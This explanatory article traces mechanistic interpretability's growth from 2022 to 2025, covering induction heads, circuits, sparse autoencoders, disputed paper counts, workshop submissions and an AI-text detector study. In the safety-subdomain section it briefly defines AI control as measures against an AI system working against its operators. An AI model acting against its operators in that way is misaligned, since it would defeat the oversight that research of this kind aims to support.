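# Mechanistic interpretability in universities, 2022 to 2025: paper counts, shared infrastructure and careers

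## What mechanistic interpretability is and where it stood in 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Instead of writing these numbers themselves, engineers run a training procedure that adjusts them little by little until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Engineers therefore "specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), and when training ends nobody knows what method the network uses.

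In 2022, most people who called their work mechanistic interpretability were at a few companies or wrote on research blogs. By 2025, the field had a regular place at the main machine learning conferences and in many university labs. How much it grew, and how much of that growth was older work under a new name, depends on how the term is defined, which is hard to settle.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) contrasts four ways to explain a network. Behavioural methods treat the network as a black box and compare its inputs with its outputs. Attributional methods trace an output back to parts of the input, for instance by highlighting the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. Concept-based methods start from an idea a person already has, such as honesty, and look for it among the network's internal values. Mechanistic methods start from the network's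 parts (neurons, layers, connections) and work upwards, aiming to describe the steps from input to output as explicitly as pseudocode, if possible.

### Completing "ABABA"

A language model given the sequence "ABABA" will continue the pattern and predict "B", but it must arrive at that prediction by arithmetic. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out how in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), using models small enough to analyze completely.

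Their models were transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (here, each letter counts as one token) and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. The model computes these numbers, called activations, anew for each input, while its weights stay the same. Each layer updates the activations, and components called attention heads carry information from one position to another.

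Two heads work together on "ABABA". The first, in an early layer, copies into each position a record of the token just before it, so the second and fourth positions, both B, record that an A came before them. The second head, in a later layer, compares the final A with those records and puts most of its weight on the positions that follow an A. It copies the token there, B, which raises the probability of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues named this second head an induction head. The two heads have to be in different layers, so models with only one layer have no induction heads.

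The same pair of heads works for any A and any B. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested for such heads with repeated strings of random tokens, which a model can't predict from memorised phrases. They also used interventions, which are deliberate changes to a model's internal values during a run, made to see how the output changes. The crudest intervention is ablation, which disables a component. Their evidence covers 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models with only attention layers, they reported strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. For large models, they described the evidence as mainly correlational.

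The two heads together make up a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out an identifiable task. The word comes from earlier work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier, InceptionV1, and found neurons that respond to curves at one angle. Simpler curve detectors connect to such a neuron through strong positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. To check this interpretation, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the trained one.

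Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations alone. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. In the "ABABA" case, a probe could show that the activations at the second position contain the fact "an A came before". Researchers would need an intervention to show that the prediction of B depends on that fact.

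Single neurons are often hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic and pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are in effect 25 connections to disentangle. A likely cause is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, and so spreads each feature over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is meant to undo this. It rewrites the first network's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that people can interpret each one. The method became prominent after 2022. According to the index of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's researchers extracted features from a one-layer model in October 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial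 model, in May 2024.

### Four meanings of one label

All of this might suggest a tidy definition, and people have proposed several. In practice the label is loose. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings in use:

1. Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms in a network, at the level of its intermediate values.
2. Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, whether or not it establishes what causes what.
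3. Narrow cultural: any research from the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever its method.
4. Broad cultural: any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

Unlike the others, the narrow cultural meaning depends on who wrote a paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe apply it by asking whether the lead authors came into the field through the mechanistic interpretability community and the AI safety circles around it, or through computational linguistics.

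Whether a paper counts as mechanistic interpretability can depend on which meaning of the term is used. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for editing what a language model has stored. It relies on activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and observe the effect on the output. Because this is causal work on intermediate values, ROME fits both technical meanings, and it clearly belongs to interpretability at large. But in a popular guide to the field from the same year, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the mechanistic interpretability community, classed ROME as something else, even though he counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability and credited the technique to the ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the guide offered no strict technical test. Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and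 pointed to its culture and research taste.

A study that only trains probes on a language model counts as mechanistic interpretability under the broad technical meaning but not under the narrow one. Even the explanation of induction heads can fail to qualify, because some researchers on causal methods want to keep the label for explanations that run all the way from input to output. By that standard, one would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from companies, nonprofits and universities, uses the term more permissively for work on the mechanisms that let a network handle a whole class of problems, and includes probes.

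Any count of papers depends on which meaning is used. Under the broad technical meaning, the total for 2022 includes a large literature whose authors mostly never used the phrase. Under the narrow cultural meaning, there are very few conference papers before 2023. Searching for the phrase itself instead measures how many authors wanted the label, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that money and student interest gave people reasons to want it that were unrelated to method.

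### From an online journal to the conferences

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Olah and other researchers at OpenAI published in the online journal *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah has since explained that he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, the pixel-highlighting methods that then dominated interpretability in computer vision and that many researchers had begun to distrust.

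The plan was to go through InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one. Distill's editors conceded on the thread's home page that a single circuit was "a small and unusual topic for a paper" by the standards of machine learning. They therefore invited short articles, labelled them early-stage exploratory research, and ran the project through an open Slack channel. They described the format as part social media thread, part workshop and part essay collection.

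Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, turned from images to language, and kept publishing in much the same way on their own website. The paper by Elhage and colleagues opened the new series in December 2021 with the first explicit definition of the field. They wrote that mechanistic interpretability attempts to reverse engineer a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might turn "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". The induction heads paper followed on the same site in March 2022. The team also published a good deal of less formal material. In Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos*, it asked viewers to treat the recordings like talks on early results at a group meeting, and warned that errors were "very possible". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) continued this practice by including minor findings that the team thought it would probably never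 write up as a paper.

Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic interpretability researchers outside the companies shared most of their work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum (two sites where people regularly discuss the risks of advanced AI), on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Many had come from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning, because they feared that language models might one day threaten humanity and hoped that understanding the models would help. An academic community in computational linguistics had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016 and had run its own workshop since 2018. The newcomers knew little about that work, which later caused resentment.

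The first conference papers from the mechanistic interpretability community came out around 2023. In one, Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) and found that it used Fourier transforms, which people would not normally use for this task. In another, Wang and colleagues described a circuit for picking out the indirect object of a sentence. Other researchers soon took up the vocabulary. *Learning Transformer Programs*, an oral presentation at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, aimed to train transformers that are "mechanistically interpretable by design". In 2024 the ICML conference accepted *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a study of how induction heads form during training, as a main-conference paper. Researchers had introduced the induction head on a company website within the previous three years.

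### What earns credit, and why it mattered

In most sciences journal articles count most, but in machine learning conference papers do, above all those at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where several reviewers judge each full submission and most are rejected. ACL and EMNLP are the equivalent conferences in computational linguistics. Hiring committees give less weight to workshop papers. Workshops are usually one-day events attached to a conference, and their reviewers are more lenient. Preprints are manuscripts that researchers post on a public server without peer review, though some are cited a great many times. Blog posts rank last, however good they are. The same work can move up this ranking. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, posted their review as a preprint in January 2025 and published the peer-reviewed version that September in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal. People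 in the field still care about the distinction. In their survey of November 2026, Barez and colleagues colour some of their citations by whether the work is formally published.

Distill had been an attempt to get around this ladder. Its founders hoped that if a journal published explanations and interactive articles, their authors would get ordinary academic credit for them. When the journal went on hiatus in July 2021, its editors said they no longer believed this, in a statement that Olah helped draft (Distill, 2021). They had concluded that liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were not persuaded by Distill calling itself a journal. If they were right, a graduate student whose best work was a web article could expect full credit from some departments and almost none from others, which makes such work risky for someone who will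 have to apply to many.

Recruitment gave people worried about AI risk a further reason to care about mechanistic interpretability. Much of their work was difficult to promote in universities. Dan Hendrycks wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that an earlier agenda paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), was for an academic audience, much of which would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. By contrast, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, called mechanistic interpretability "especially well suited for publication in classic academic venues" because it was less speculative than other safety work and overlapped with established fields.

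Commenters on their LessWrong post described how this might work. One reported that experienced academics thought the field's goals too ambitious, and that pressure to be productive, as measured by figures like the h-index (20 for a researcher with 20 papers cited at least 20 times each), steered them towards safer topics. The same commenter said published results could show that the problem was tractable. Another, who had students at the University of Melbourne, expected colleagues to switch only if the work was interesting in itself or "likely to be high status", and wanted to recruit them on those terms. These are a few insiders' impressions, but they show that some people in the community saw academic rewards as a way to draw researchers into the field.

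Others thought the reward itself was dangerous, because a better understanding of networks might help companies build more powerful ones. One commenter warned that machine learning researchers would give the most prestige to whatever sped up their own work. Nate Soares, whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan had asked for, ideally wanted a large interpretability community that shared its results freely among its members but with no one else. Nanda wanted a large field with "significant effort from academia" and strongly opposed secrecy. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the post as an example of advocacy against publication, but Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

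## Counts of accepted papers at the main conferences

Accepted papers are the easiest part of the field's growth to measure because conferences publish full lists of them, but the totals still vary a good deal. For 2024, one method gives 27 papers on mechanistic interpretability at five conferences, while another gives about 61 at only three of those five. The term "mechanistic interpretability" is used so loosely that anyone counting has to choose a test that a computer can apply to thousands of papers, and different counts use different tests.

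Together, ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and CVPR (the main computer vision conference) accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so the number of papers on a topic would have more than doubled even if its share of all papers stayed the same. A topic's share therefore matters as much as its number of papers.

### Papers with the phrase as a keyword

Those conference totals come from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which examines whether AI topics grow gradually or in sudden jumps. Khanbayov and Kurban collected 80,814 papers from the five conferences for 2017 to 2025. They used a program called KeyBERT to take a few topic labels for each paper from its title and any keywords its authors supplied. KeyBERT converts this text and each phrase in it into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then keeps the phrases whose numbers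 are closest to those of the whole text. Khanbayov and Kurban then merged different spellings of the same topic and counted the papers under each label.

The count for "mechanistic interpretability" was 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The five conferences accepted 12,121, 14,399 and 19,800 papers in those years, so the topic's share rose from about 0.11% to 0.19% and then to 0.51%. From 2023 to 2025, the number of papers on the topic grew 7.7-fold, while the total number of accepted papers grew 1.6-fold.

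Most of these labels are narrow, so one paper in 200 is a larger share than it may sound. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, had 97 papers in 2025. Even the most common label, "large language models", had only about 1,296.

Khanbayov and Kurban list ten young topics with rapid growth, including mechanistic interpretability. Eight of the other nine grew faster between 2024 and 2025. Papers labelled "reasoning", for instance, went from 47 to 216, a 4.6-fold increase, compared with 3.7-fold for mechanistic interpretability. The list includes only topics that first appeared in the data between 2022 and 2024. Before then, hardly anyone at these conferences used "mechanistic interpretability" as a keyword, even if they studied the insides of their networks.

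The older, plain label "interpretability" also grew. In its best year between 2023 and 2025 it had 4.4 times as many papers as in 2022, while the conferences as a whole grew 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025. If authors had simply swapped the old word for the new phrase, the old word should have declined. Its growth is only weak evidence against a swap, because the program may give a single paper both labels.

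A keyword count misses papers whose authors chose other words. Alice Rigg's personal list of interesting papers submitted to ICLR 2025 includes many of these. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* are about the internals of networks, but neither title contains the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, such a paper would count only if its authors had listed the phrase as a keyword.

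The merging of labels was also incomplete. Khanbayov and Kurban's overall ranking of topics lists "large language model" first and "large language models" second. If a plural can be counted as a separate topic, "circuit discovery" or "mechanistic analysis" probably can be too.

The papers counted under the label in 2025 came from only three of the five conferences. The three were probably ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. If so, about 0.8% of the papers accepted there were on the topic.

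Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They base this on a test that a topic passes if it is new, has grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, appears at three or more of the conferences, and has between 5 and 300 papers a year. When they applied the test to 2022, 71 topics passed, and 19 of those had tripled by 2025. Another 11 topics tripled without passing, including interpretability, which was too old to qualify. On that record, about one in four topics that pass the test go on to triple, which for mechanistic interpretability would mean 300 papers, the bottom of the projected range.

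### Explainability papers read by a language model

A language model can also read each paper and answer questions about it. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used one to survey explainable AI (XAI), the wider field of methods for explaining what machine learning models do. They argue that XAI keeps producing new methods without first settling what an explanation is for, and they wanted figures on what the field publishes.

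The study covered papers from the 2023 and 2024 editions of NeurIPS and ICML and the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICLR whose abstracts contained "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then screened these for papers mainly about explaining machine learning models, which left 617. The model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the paper proposes a new method or includes a study with human users. One question was whether the paper claims to be primarily about mechanistic interpretability.

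The share of papers with a "yes" for mechanistic interpretability rose at all three conferences. From 2023 to 2024 it rose from 7.9% to 17.3% at ICML and from 17.7% to 23.4% at NeurIPS. At ICLR it rose from 19.6% in 2024 to 30.1% in 2025. The average over the six editions was 19%, below concept-based explanations (31%) and just above feature attribution (18%), the family of methods that includes saliency maps.

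Moshkovitz and colleagues give percentages for each conference, which can be converted to approximate numbers of papers. At ICML in 2023, the smallest nonzero share for any question is 2.63%, or one paper in 38, so the mechanistic share of 7.89% is 3 papers. The same method gives about 81 XAI papers at ICML in 2024, 114 and 126 at the two NeurIPS conferences, and 92 and 163 at the two ICLR conferences. The six estimates add up to 614, close to the reported total of 617, so the method seems to work.

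By these derived figures, mechanistic papers rose from about 3 to 14 at ICML (0.2% to 0.5% of all accepted papers), from 20 to 29 at NeurIPS (0.6% to 0.7%) and from 18 to 49 at ICLR (0.8% to 1.3%). The percentages are based on Khanbayov and Kurban's totals for accepted papers.

Some of the percentages are based on small numbers. ICML's share more than doubled because 3 papers became 14, and a handful of different reviewer decisions could have changed that a lot. None of the three conferences' increases is big enough on its own to rule out chance, but together they are more convincing.

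The language model's accuracy is less certain. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen answers and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The answers were also spread over 20 questions, so at most one or two can have been about mechanistic interpretability. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability research on language, also relied on a language model. One of its authors annotated 100 papers by hand and found that 96% of those the model had marked as relevant were relevant.

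Wrongly classifying papers as mechanistic affects the yearly shares more than the trend. If the model misclassified one paper in ten this way every year, all the shares would be too high, but the error wouldn't make them rise over time. It would create a false rise only if it were more frequent among newer papers, which could happen if, say, more authors mentioned mechanistic interpretability in passing.

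The model also never applies its 20 questions to papers whose abstracts contain none of the four search words, so a study of attention heads can be left out for that reason. Papers on sparse autoencoders may be missed too, because the question about concept-based explanations mentions them by name. A paper can get a "yes" on both that question and the one about mechanistic interpretability, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many papers on sparse autoencoders present themselves as mechanistic interpretability. Those that do not are missing from the mechanistic count, although most people in the field would include them.

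As a further check, Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same procedure to the 2025 editions of ACL and CVPR. The mechanistic share was 26.8% at ACL, near the level at ICLR, and only 7.7% at CVPR. This suggests the interest was mostly in language models, even though the Circuits thread started with images. The paper counts derived from these shares are less certain here, because the percentages fit totals of 56 papers at ACL and 26 at CVPR, while Moshkovitz and colleagues say they analysed 108 and 79. The smaller totals give about 15 mechanistic papers at ACL and 2 at CVPR, and the larger ones would give about 29 and 6.

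### Interpretability among AI safety papers

In 2026 a small grant-funded project did a much larger count, covering all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. It used another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (in the sense of highly capable or misaligned systems); truthfulness, reliability and XAI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains.

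The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. Safety papers rose from 1.0% to 6.1% of all accepted papers over that period. Growth was fastest between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers grew 3.7-fold and the total number of accepted papers grew by about a third.

Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, or 28%. Alignment training is second, with 457. Adversarial robustness, which studies how models stand up to inputs designed to fool them, is third, with 298. Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, has 164. Control, which deals with measures meant to prevent harm even if an AI system works against its operators, has only 9.

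Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain in the early 2020s, until interpretability passed it in 2023. The project charts interpretability's yearly figures without printing the numbers, but the yearly safety totals limit what they could be. The three conferences accepted 215 safety papers of all kinds from 2019 to 2023, so at least 442 of the 657 interpretability papers, or two thirds, must date from 2024 or later. Interpretability was still behind robustness in 2022, so it had at most 24 of that year's 48 safety papers.

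The total of 657 differs in scope from a count of mechanistic interpretability papers. It can include papers on other ways of interpreting a model if the abstract connects them to the safety of advanced systems, and it can omit a thorough circuit analysis presented as pure science or as a way to make an ordinary classifier more reliable. The project's write-up describes the boundary with XAI as fuzzy. It publishes the model's reasoning for each paper but reports no error rate for the topic labels.

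*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides a partial check on the safety totals. Silva and Oduro criticise the AI safety field for neglecting harm to Black people, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate its size. They also used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract. Their 69,290 papers came from ten conferences, three of which specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI. By their count, safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 0.7% and 6.1% in the grant-funded project's count.

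The close match is less impressive than it looks, because two language models that read the same kind of text with similar definitions may well make similar mistakes. Silva and Oduro call their definitions their main design decision. They count work on interpreting highly capable systems as safety, and group explanations of "narrow or deployed models" with reliability. A study of induction heads in a two-layer transformer could reasonably go in either category.

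### Database searches and preprints

The simplest approach is to search a publication database for the phrase. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, which is best known for indexing journals. They found 3 publications for "mechanistic interpretability" in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024, compared with 934, 1,274 and 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". The count for the newer phrase grew faster, but in 2024 it was still little more than 1% of the count for the older one.

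The count grew nearly eightfold, from 3 to 23, but one extra paper in the starting year would noticeably change that ratio. The figures are also unstable. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that a search for the phrase on 17 April 2025 found a total of 24 papers, but their three yearly figures add up to 35.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two difficulties with such searches. The first, "exclusion", is missing relevant work because its authors never use the phrase or because they publish on blogs that the databases don't cover. The second, "broadness", is finding irrelevant work. Biologists, physicists and engineers wrote about mechanistic explanations long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. In PubMed, a medical database, most of the results were about medicine, including a study that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain tumour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka narrowed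 their search of Scopus, a general database, by adding "machine learning". Their chart of the Scopus results shows notable growth from 2020.

Broad search terms also bring unrelated papers into lists of conference papers. To compile the ICLR list, Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles that contained words such as "mechanism", "feature" or "sparse", and picked out the ones that looked interesting. Rigg still marked 9 of the first 97 entries as not about interpretability, including papers on decoding brain scans and recommending music. Another entry on the list applies the field's vocabulary to biological neurons, reporting that those in the auditory cortex switch "from polysemantic to monosemantic under anesthesia".

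Preprints give a larger and earlier picture. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a post on LessWrong, counts those on the public server arXiv that concern mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing. Its author dropped the bare word "interpretability" from the search because it had been catching almost all of general machine learning. The count is about 34 for 2020, 69 for 2021 and 657 for 2025. (By coincidence, the last figure equals the total of interpretability papers in the AI safety count.)

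Preprints from 2025 outnumber accepted papers with the keyword by more than six to one. Much of the gap comes from the extra terms in the preprint search, since probing alone has a large literature. The rest consists of manuscripts that were rejected, were still under review, or went to workshops, journals and other conferences.

According to the same post, preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. This method began as safety research and became a standard part of building commercial models. Interpretability is the largest safety subdomain partly because other successful safety topics are no longer called safety. If all the preprints on this method still counted as safety, interpretability would probably not be the largest.

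### Why the totals differ

In the table, an asterisk marks counts derived from published percentages, and a dash means there is no figure for that year.

| Source | What it counts | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Papers with the keyword, five conferences | – | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Mainly mechanistic XAI papers, ICML | – | 3* | 14* | – |
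| Moshkovitz and colleagues | The same, NeurIPS | – | 20* | 29* | – |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | The same, ICLR | – | – | 18* | 49* |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | The same, ACL and CVPR | – | – | – | 17 to 35* |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science results for the phrase | 3 | 9 | 23 | – |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | Preprints, three search terms | – | – | – | 657 |
| Grant-funded project | All AI safety papers, three conferences | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 |
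| Grant-funded project | Interpretability papers within AI safety (657 for 2019 to 2026) | – | – | – | – |
| Silva and Oduro | All AI safety papers, ten conferences | – | – | – | 1,290* |

The fairest comparison is for 2024, when two of the methods covered the same three conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues' percentages imply about 61 mechanistic papers at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. Khanbayov and Kurban found 27 with the keyword, even though they also searched ACL and CVPR. Most of this difference must come from how the two methods identify mechanistic papers. A language model that reads a paper can recognise circuit analysis even if the title and keywords don't mention it.

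In Khanbayov and Kurban's own data, changing the rule for which papers count can have an even larger effect. In 2025, about 1,296 papers have the exact label "large language models", but 3,720 have a keyword that includes the words "language model". For reinforcement learning, about 595 papers have the exact label, and about 1,202 have that or a related label. If the same is true of mechanistic interpretability, its 100 papers could easily be 200 or 300 under a broader rule.

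Sources disagree even on the conference totals. Khanbayov and Kurban give 4,547 papers for ACL in 2025, while Silva and Oduro give 1,698 in the main track. Using Silva and Oduro's ACL totals instead would raise the share of papers with the keyword from 0.11% to 0.13% in 2023 and from 0.51% to 0.59% in 2025, but would hardly change the rate of growth.

The growth rates are much closer together than the totals. Between 2023 and 2024, papers with the keyword grew 2.1-fold and Web of Science results 2.6-fold. The mechanistic papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted at ICML and NeurIPS together grew 1.9-fold, from about 23 to 43, while the five conferences grew 1.2-fold. Over the following year, papers with the keyword grew 3.7-fold and mechanistic papers at ICLR 2.7-fold, both much faster than the conferences.

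This would happen if each method counted a roughly constant share of the same growing literature. A strict test would give a lower total than a loose one, but both totals would double when the literature doubled.

These methods may agree because they all depend on how authors describe their own work, whether in a keyword, a title or an abstract. If the number of people who analyse model internals had stayed the same since 2022, but more of them had called their work mechanistic interpretability each year, the keyword count and the database results would still have risen. The count based on the language model's answers would have risen too, because Moshkovitz and colleagues asked what each paper claims to be about. None of the counts in the table rules this out. That would require defining the field by its methods, for example as all papers that intervene on a model's activations, and applying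 the same definition to every year.

The AI safety totals are a little less exposed to the problem because they don't depend on one phrase. They are still exposed to some extent, because authors had more reason to mention safety in their abstracts as it became more fashionable, and both language models worked from titles and abstracts.

### Acceptance rates, quality and causes

Lists of accepted papers leave out the rejected ones, so a student choosing a topic can't use them to work out the chance that a paper on it gets in. Across all topics, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout these years. At those rates, the 49 or so mechanistic papers at ICLR 2025 would have come from roughly 160 to 250 submissions. But the same number could have come from 400 submissions, which would make the topic unusually hard to publish on, or from 100, which would make it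 unusually easy.

Acceptance is also a rough measure of quality, because reviewers can disagree widely. Rigg recorded scores of 3, 8, 8, 10 and 10 for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Paper counts treat all accepted papers equally. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that they don't weight papers by citations, so an influential paper in a declining topic counts no more than a forgettable one in a popular topic.

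Of the XAI papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues studied, 77% propose a new method, 56% claim to test whether their explanations are faithful to the model, and 11% include a study with human users. These figures cover all of XAI, not just mechanistic interpretability. Moshkovitz and colleagues also stress that the language model they used recorded only what the papers claim, and did not judge whether the tests were good.

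They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used XAI methods, most of them academics. Only 4 had used mechanistic interpretability in the project they described, while 24 had used feature attribution. The sample is small and may not be typical. Still, the two topics had about the same number of papers at the conferences, so paper counts can be a poor guide to how many people use a method.

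Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that demand for mechanistic interpretability comes from the spread of large models into medicine, law and national security, where people need to know why a model gave a particular answer. This is plausible, but they cannot test it with their data, which consist of titles, keywords and dates. Better software, new funding, more students worried about AI risk, or the field's name becoming fashionable could each have produced the same rise from 13 papers to 100.

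## Submissions to the field's own workshops

The field's own workshop has records of how many papers were submitted, while the main conferences' lists include only accepted papers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions at ICML in 2024, 320 at NeurIPS in 2025 and 801 at ICML in 2026. A workshop is less demanding than a main conference, so it is an easy place for newcomers to start.

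Submissions can rise even if the number of researchers does not. The same people may be submitting more papers each, or AI tools may have made papers so easy to write that people submit work they would once have dropped. In 2026 the workshop's program chairs published an analysis of all three editions that is relevant to each of these explanations, though they did not try to separate them.

### Three editions in two years

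The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Its organisers came from Oxford, Tel Aviv University, MIT, Berkeley and Google DeepMind, among other places. They wanted to bring together company and university researchers, who worked in "relatively disparate circles" and used slightly different terms for the same things. One organiser, announcing the event online, called it a lagging indicator that the field was gaining legitimacy as an academic subject. The workshop accepted 93 of its 143 submissions, or 65%, compared with 20% to 30% at the main conferences.

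NeurIPS scheduled the second edition for 7 December 2025. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third edition, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, puts attendance in 2025 at over 600. For the third edition, ICML provided space for only about 200 posters at the venue, so the chairs accepted other papers as virtual posters if they met the chairs' standard. The number of acceptances in 2026 therefore depends partly on a decision about floor space, so submissions are the better measure of growth.

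Submissions grew faster after August 2025, at about 3.6-fold a year compared with about 1.9-fold a year before. These are yearly rates because the 2024 and 2025 deadlines were 15 months apart, while the 2025 and 2026 deadlines were only eight and a half months apart.

Changes in the rules explain little of the earlier rise. In an email sent just before the 2025 deadline, the organisers advertised an "Expanded Scope" that included replications, critiques, software, datasets and position pieces (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Reminder*, 2025). But the 2024 organisers had already invited the last three, along with negative results and tutorials. The 2025 organisers also welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025), but the 2024 edition had allowed papers under review elsewhere too. The move from ICML to NeurIPS, a larger conference, may have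 mattered more.

The workshop changed its rules in 2026. The 2024 organisers had turned away papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed conference or journal. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited papers already accepted at ICML itself, which their authors could resubmit with almost no extra work. This probably added dozens of submissions. It is unlikely to explain most of the increase of 481 submissions between 2025 and 2026, because only 100 papers accepted at the five main conferences combined in 2025 had "mechanistic interpretability" as a keyword.

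### More authors, or more papers from each

Single-author papers made up about 9% of submissions in 2024 and 24%, or roughly 200 papers, in 2026. They account for a little over a quarter of the growth in submissions between those years. Submissions with two or more authors rose from about 130 to about 610.

In 2024, 6% of submissions came from people who were first author on more than one submission (the first author usually did most of the work). In 2026, 19% did, and one person was first author on six.

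This change had only a small effect on the total number of papers. Based on the percentages, the workshop had about 138 different first authors in 2024 and between 680 and 725 in 2026. The number of first authors grew about fivefold, and the number of papers grew 5.6-fold. If everyone in 2026 had been limited to one paper as first author, the workshop would still have received about 700.

So most of the growth came from additional people, but some of them may not have been researchers in the usual sense. As the chairs point out, anyone can now prompt an AI agent to run experiments and write them up, and get back something that looks roughly like a conference paper. A person who does this counts as a new first author, just as a new PhD student does.

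Other venues have had similar problems. At *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, single-author papers increased 13-fold in one year. The journal responded with annual quotas that allow two papers from a researcher who always submits alone and nine from one whose papers all have nine authors. ICML (2026) tightened its main-conference rules against "thinly sliced contributions", or large numbers of papers that make small variations on one theme, and said generative AI had made the problem worse.

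### What a text detector found

The chairs read hundreds of abstracts for the 2026 edition. Although they are specialists, they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. To find out how much of this was due to AI, they ran every submission and review from the three editions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. Pangram's chief executive donated the credits.

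The chairs copied their method from the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. According to NeurIPS (2026), Pangram divides a paper into stretches of about 250 to 350 words and gives each a probability of containing AI-generated text. It flags stretches with a probability above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of stretches flagged. A score of 100% means that every stretch contains text that reads like AI writing, not that AI wrote every word.

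The position-track organisers tested the detector, Pangram, before using it to reject papers. They ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, which predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. They also took ten passages from that conference and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proofread, polish, rewrite or replace them. Pangram flagged the passages that the model had written itself, but none that the model had only proofread or lightly edited. Ten passages is a small test, though the result agrees with earlier audits that put the false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

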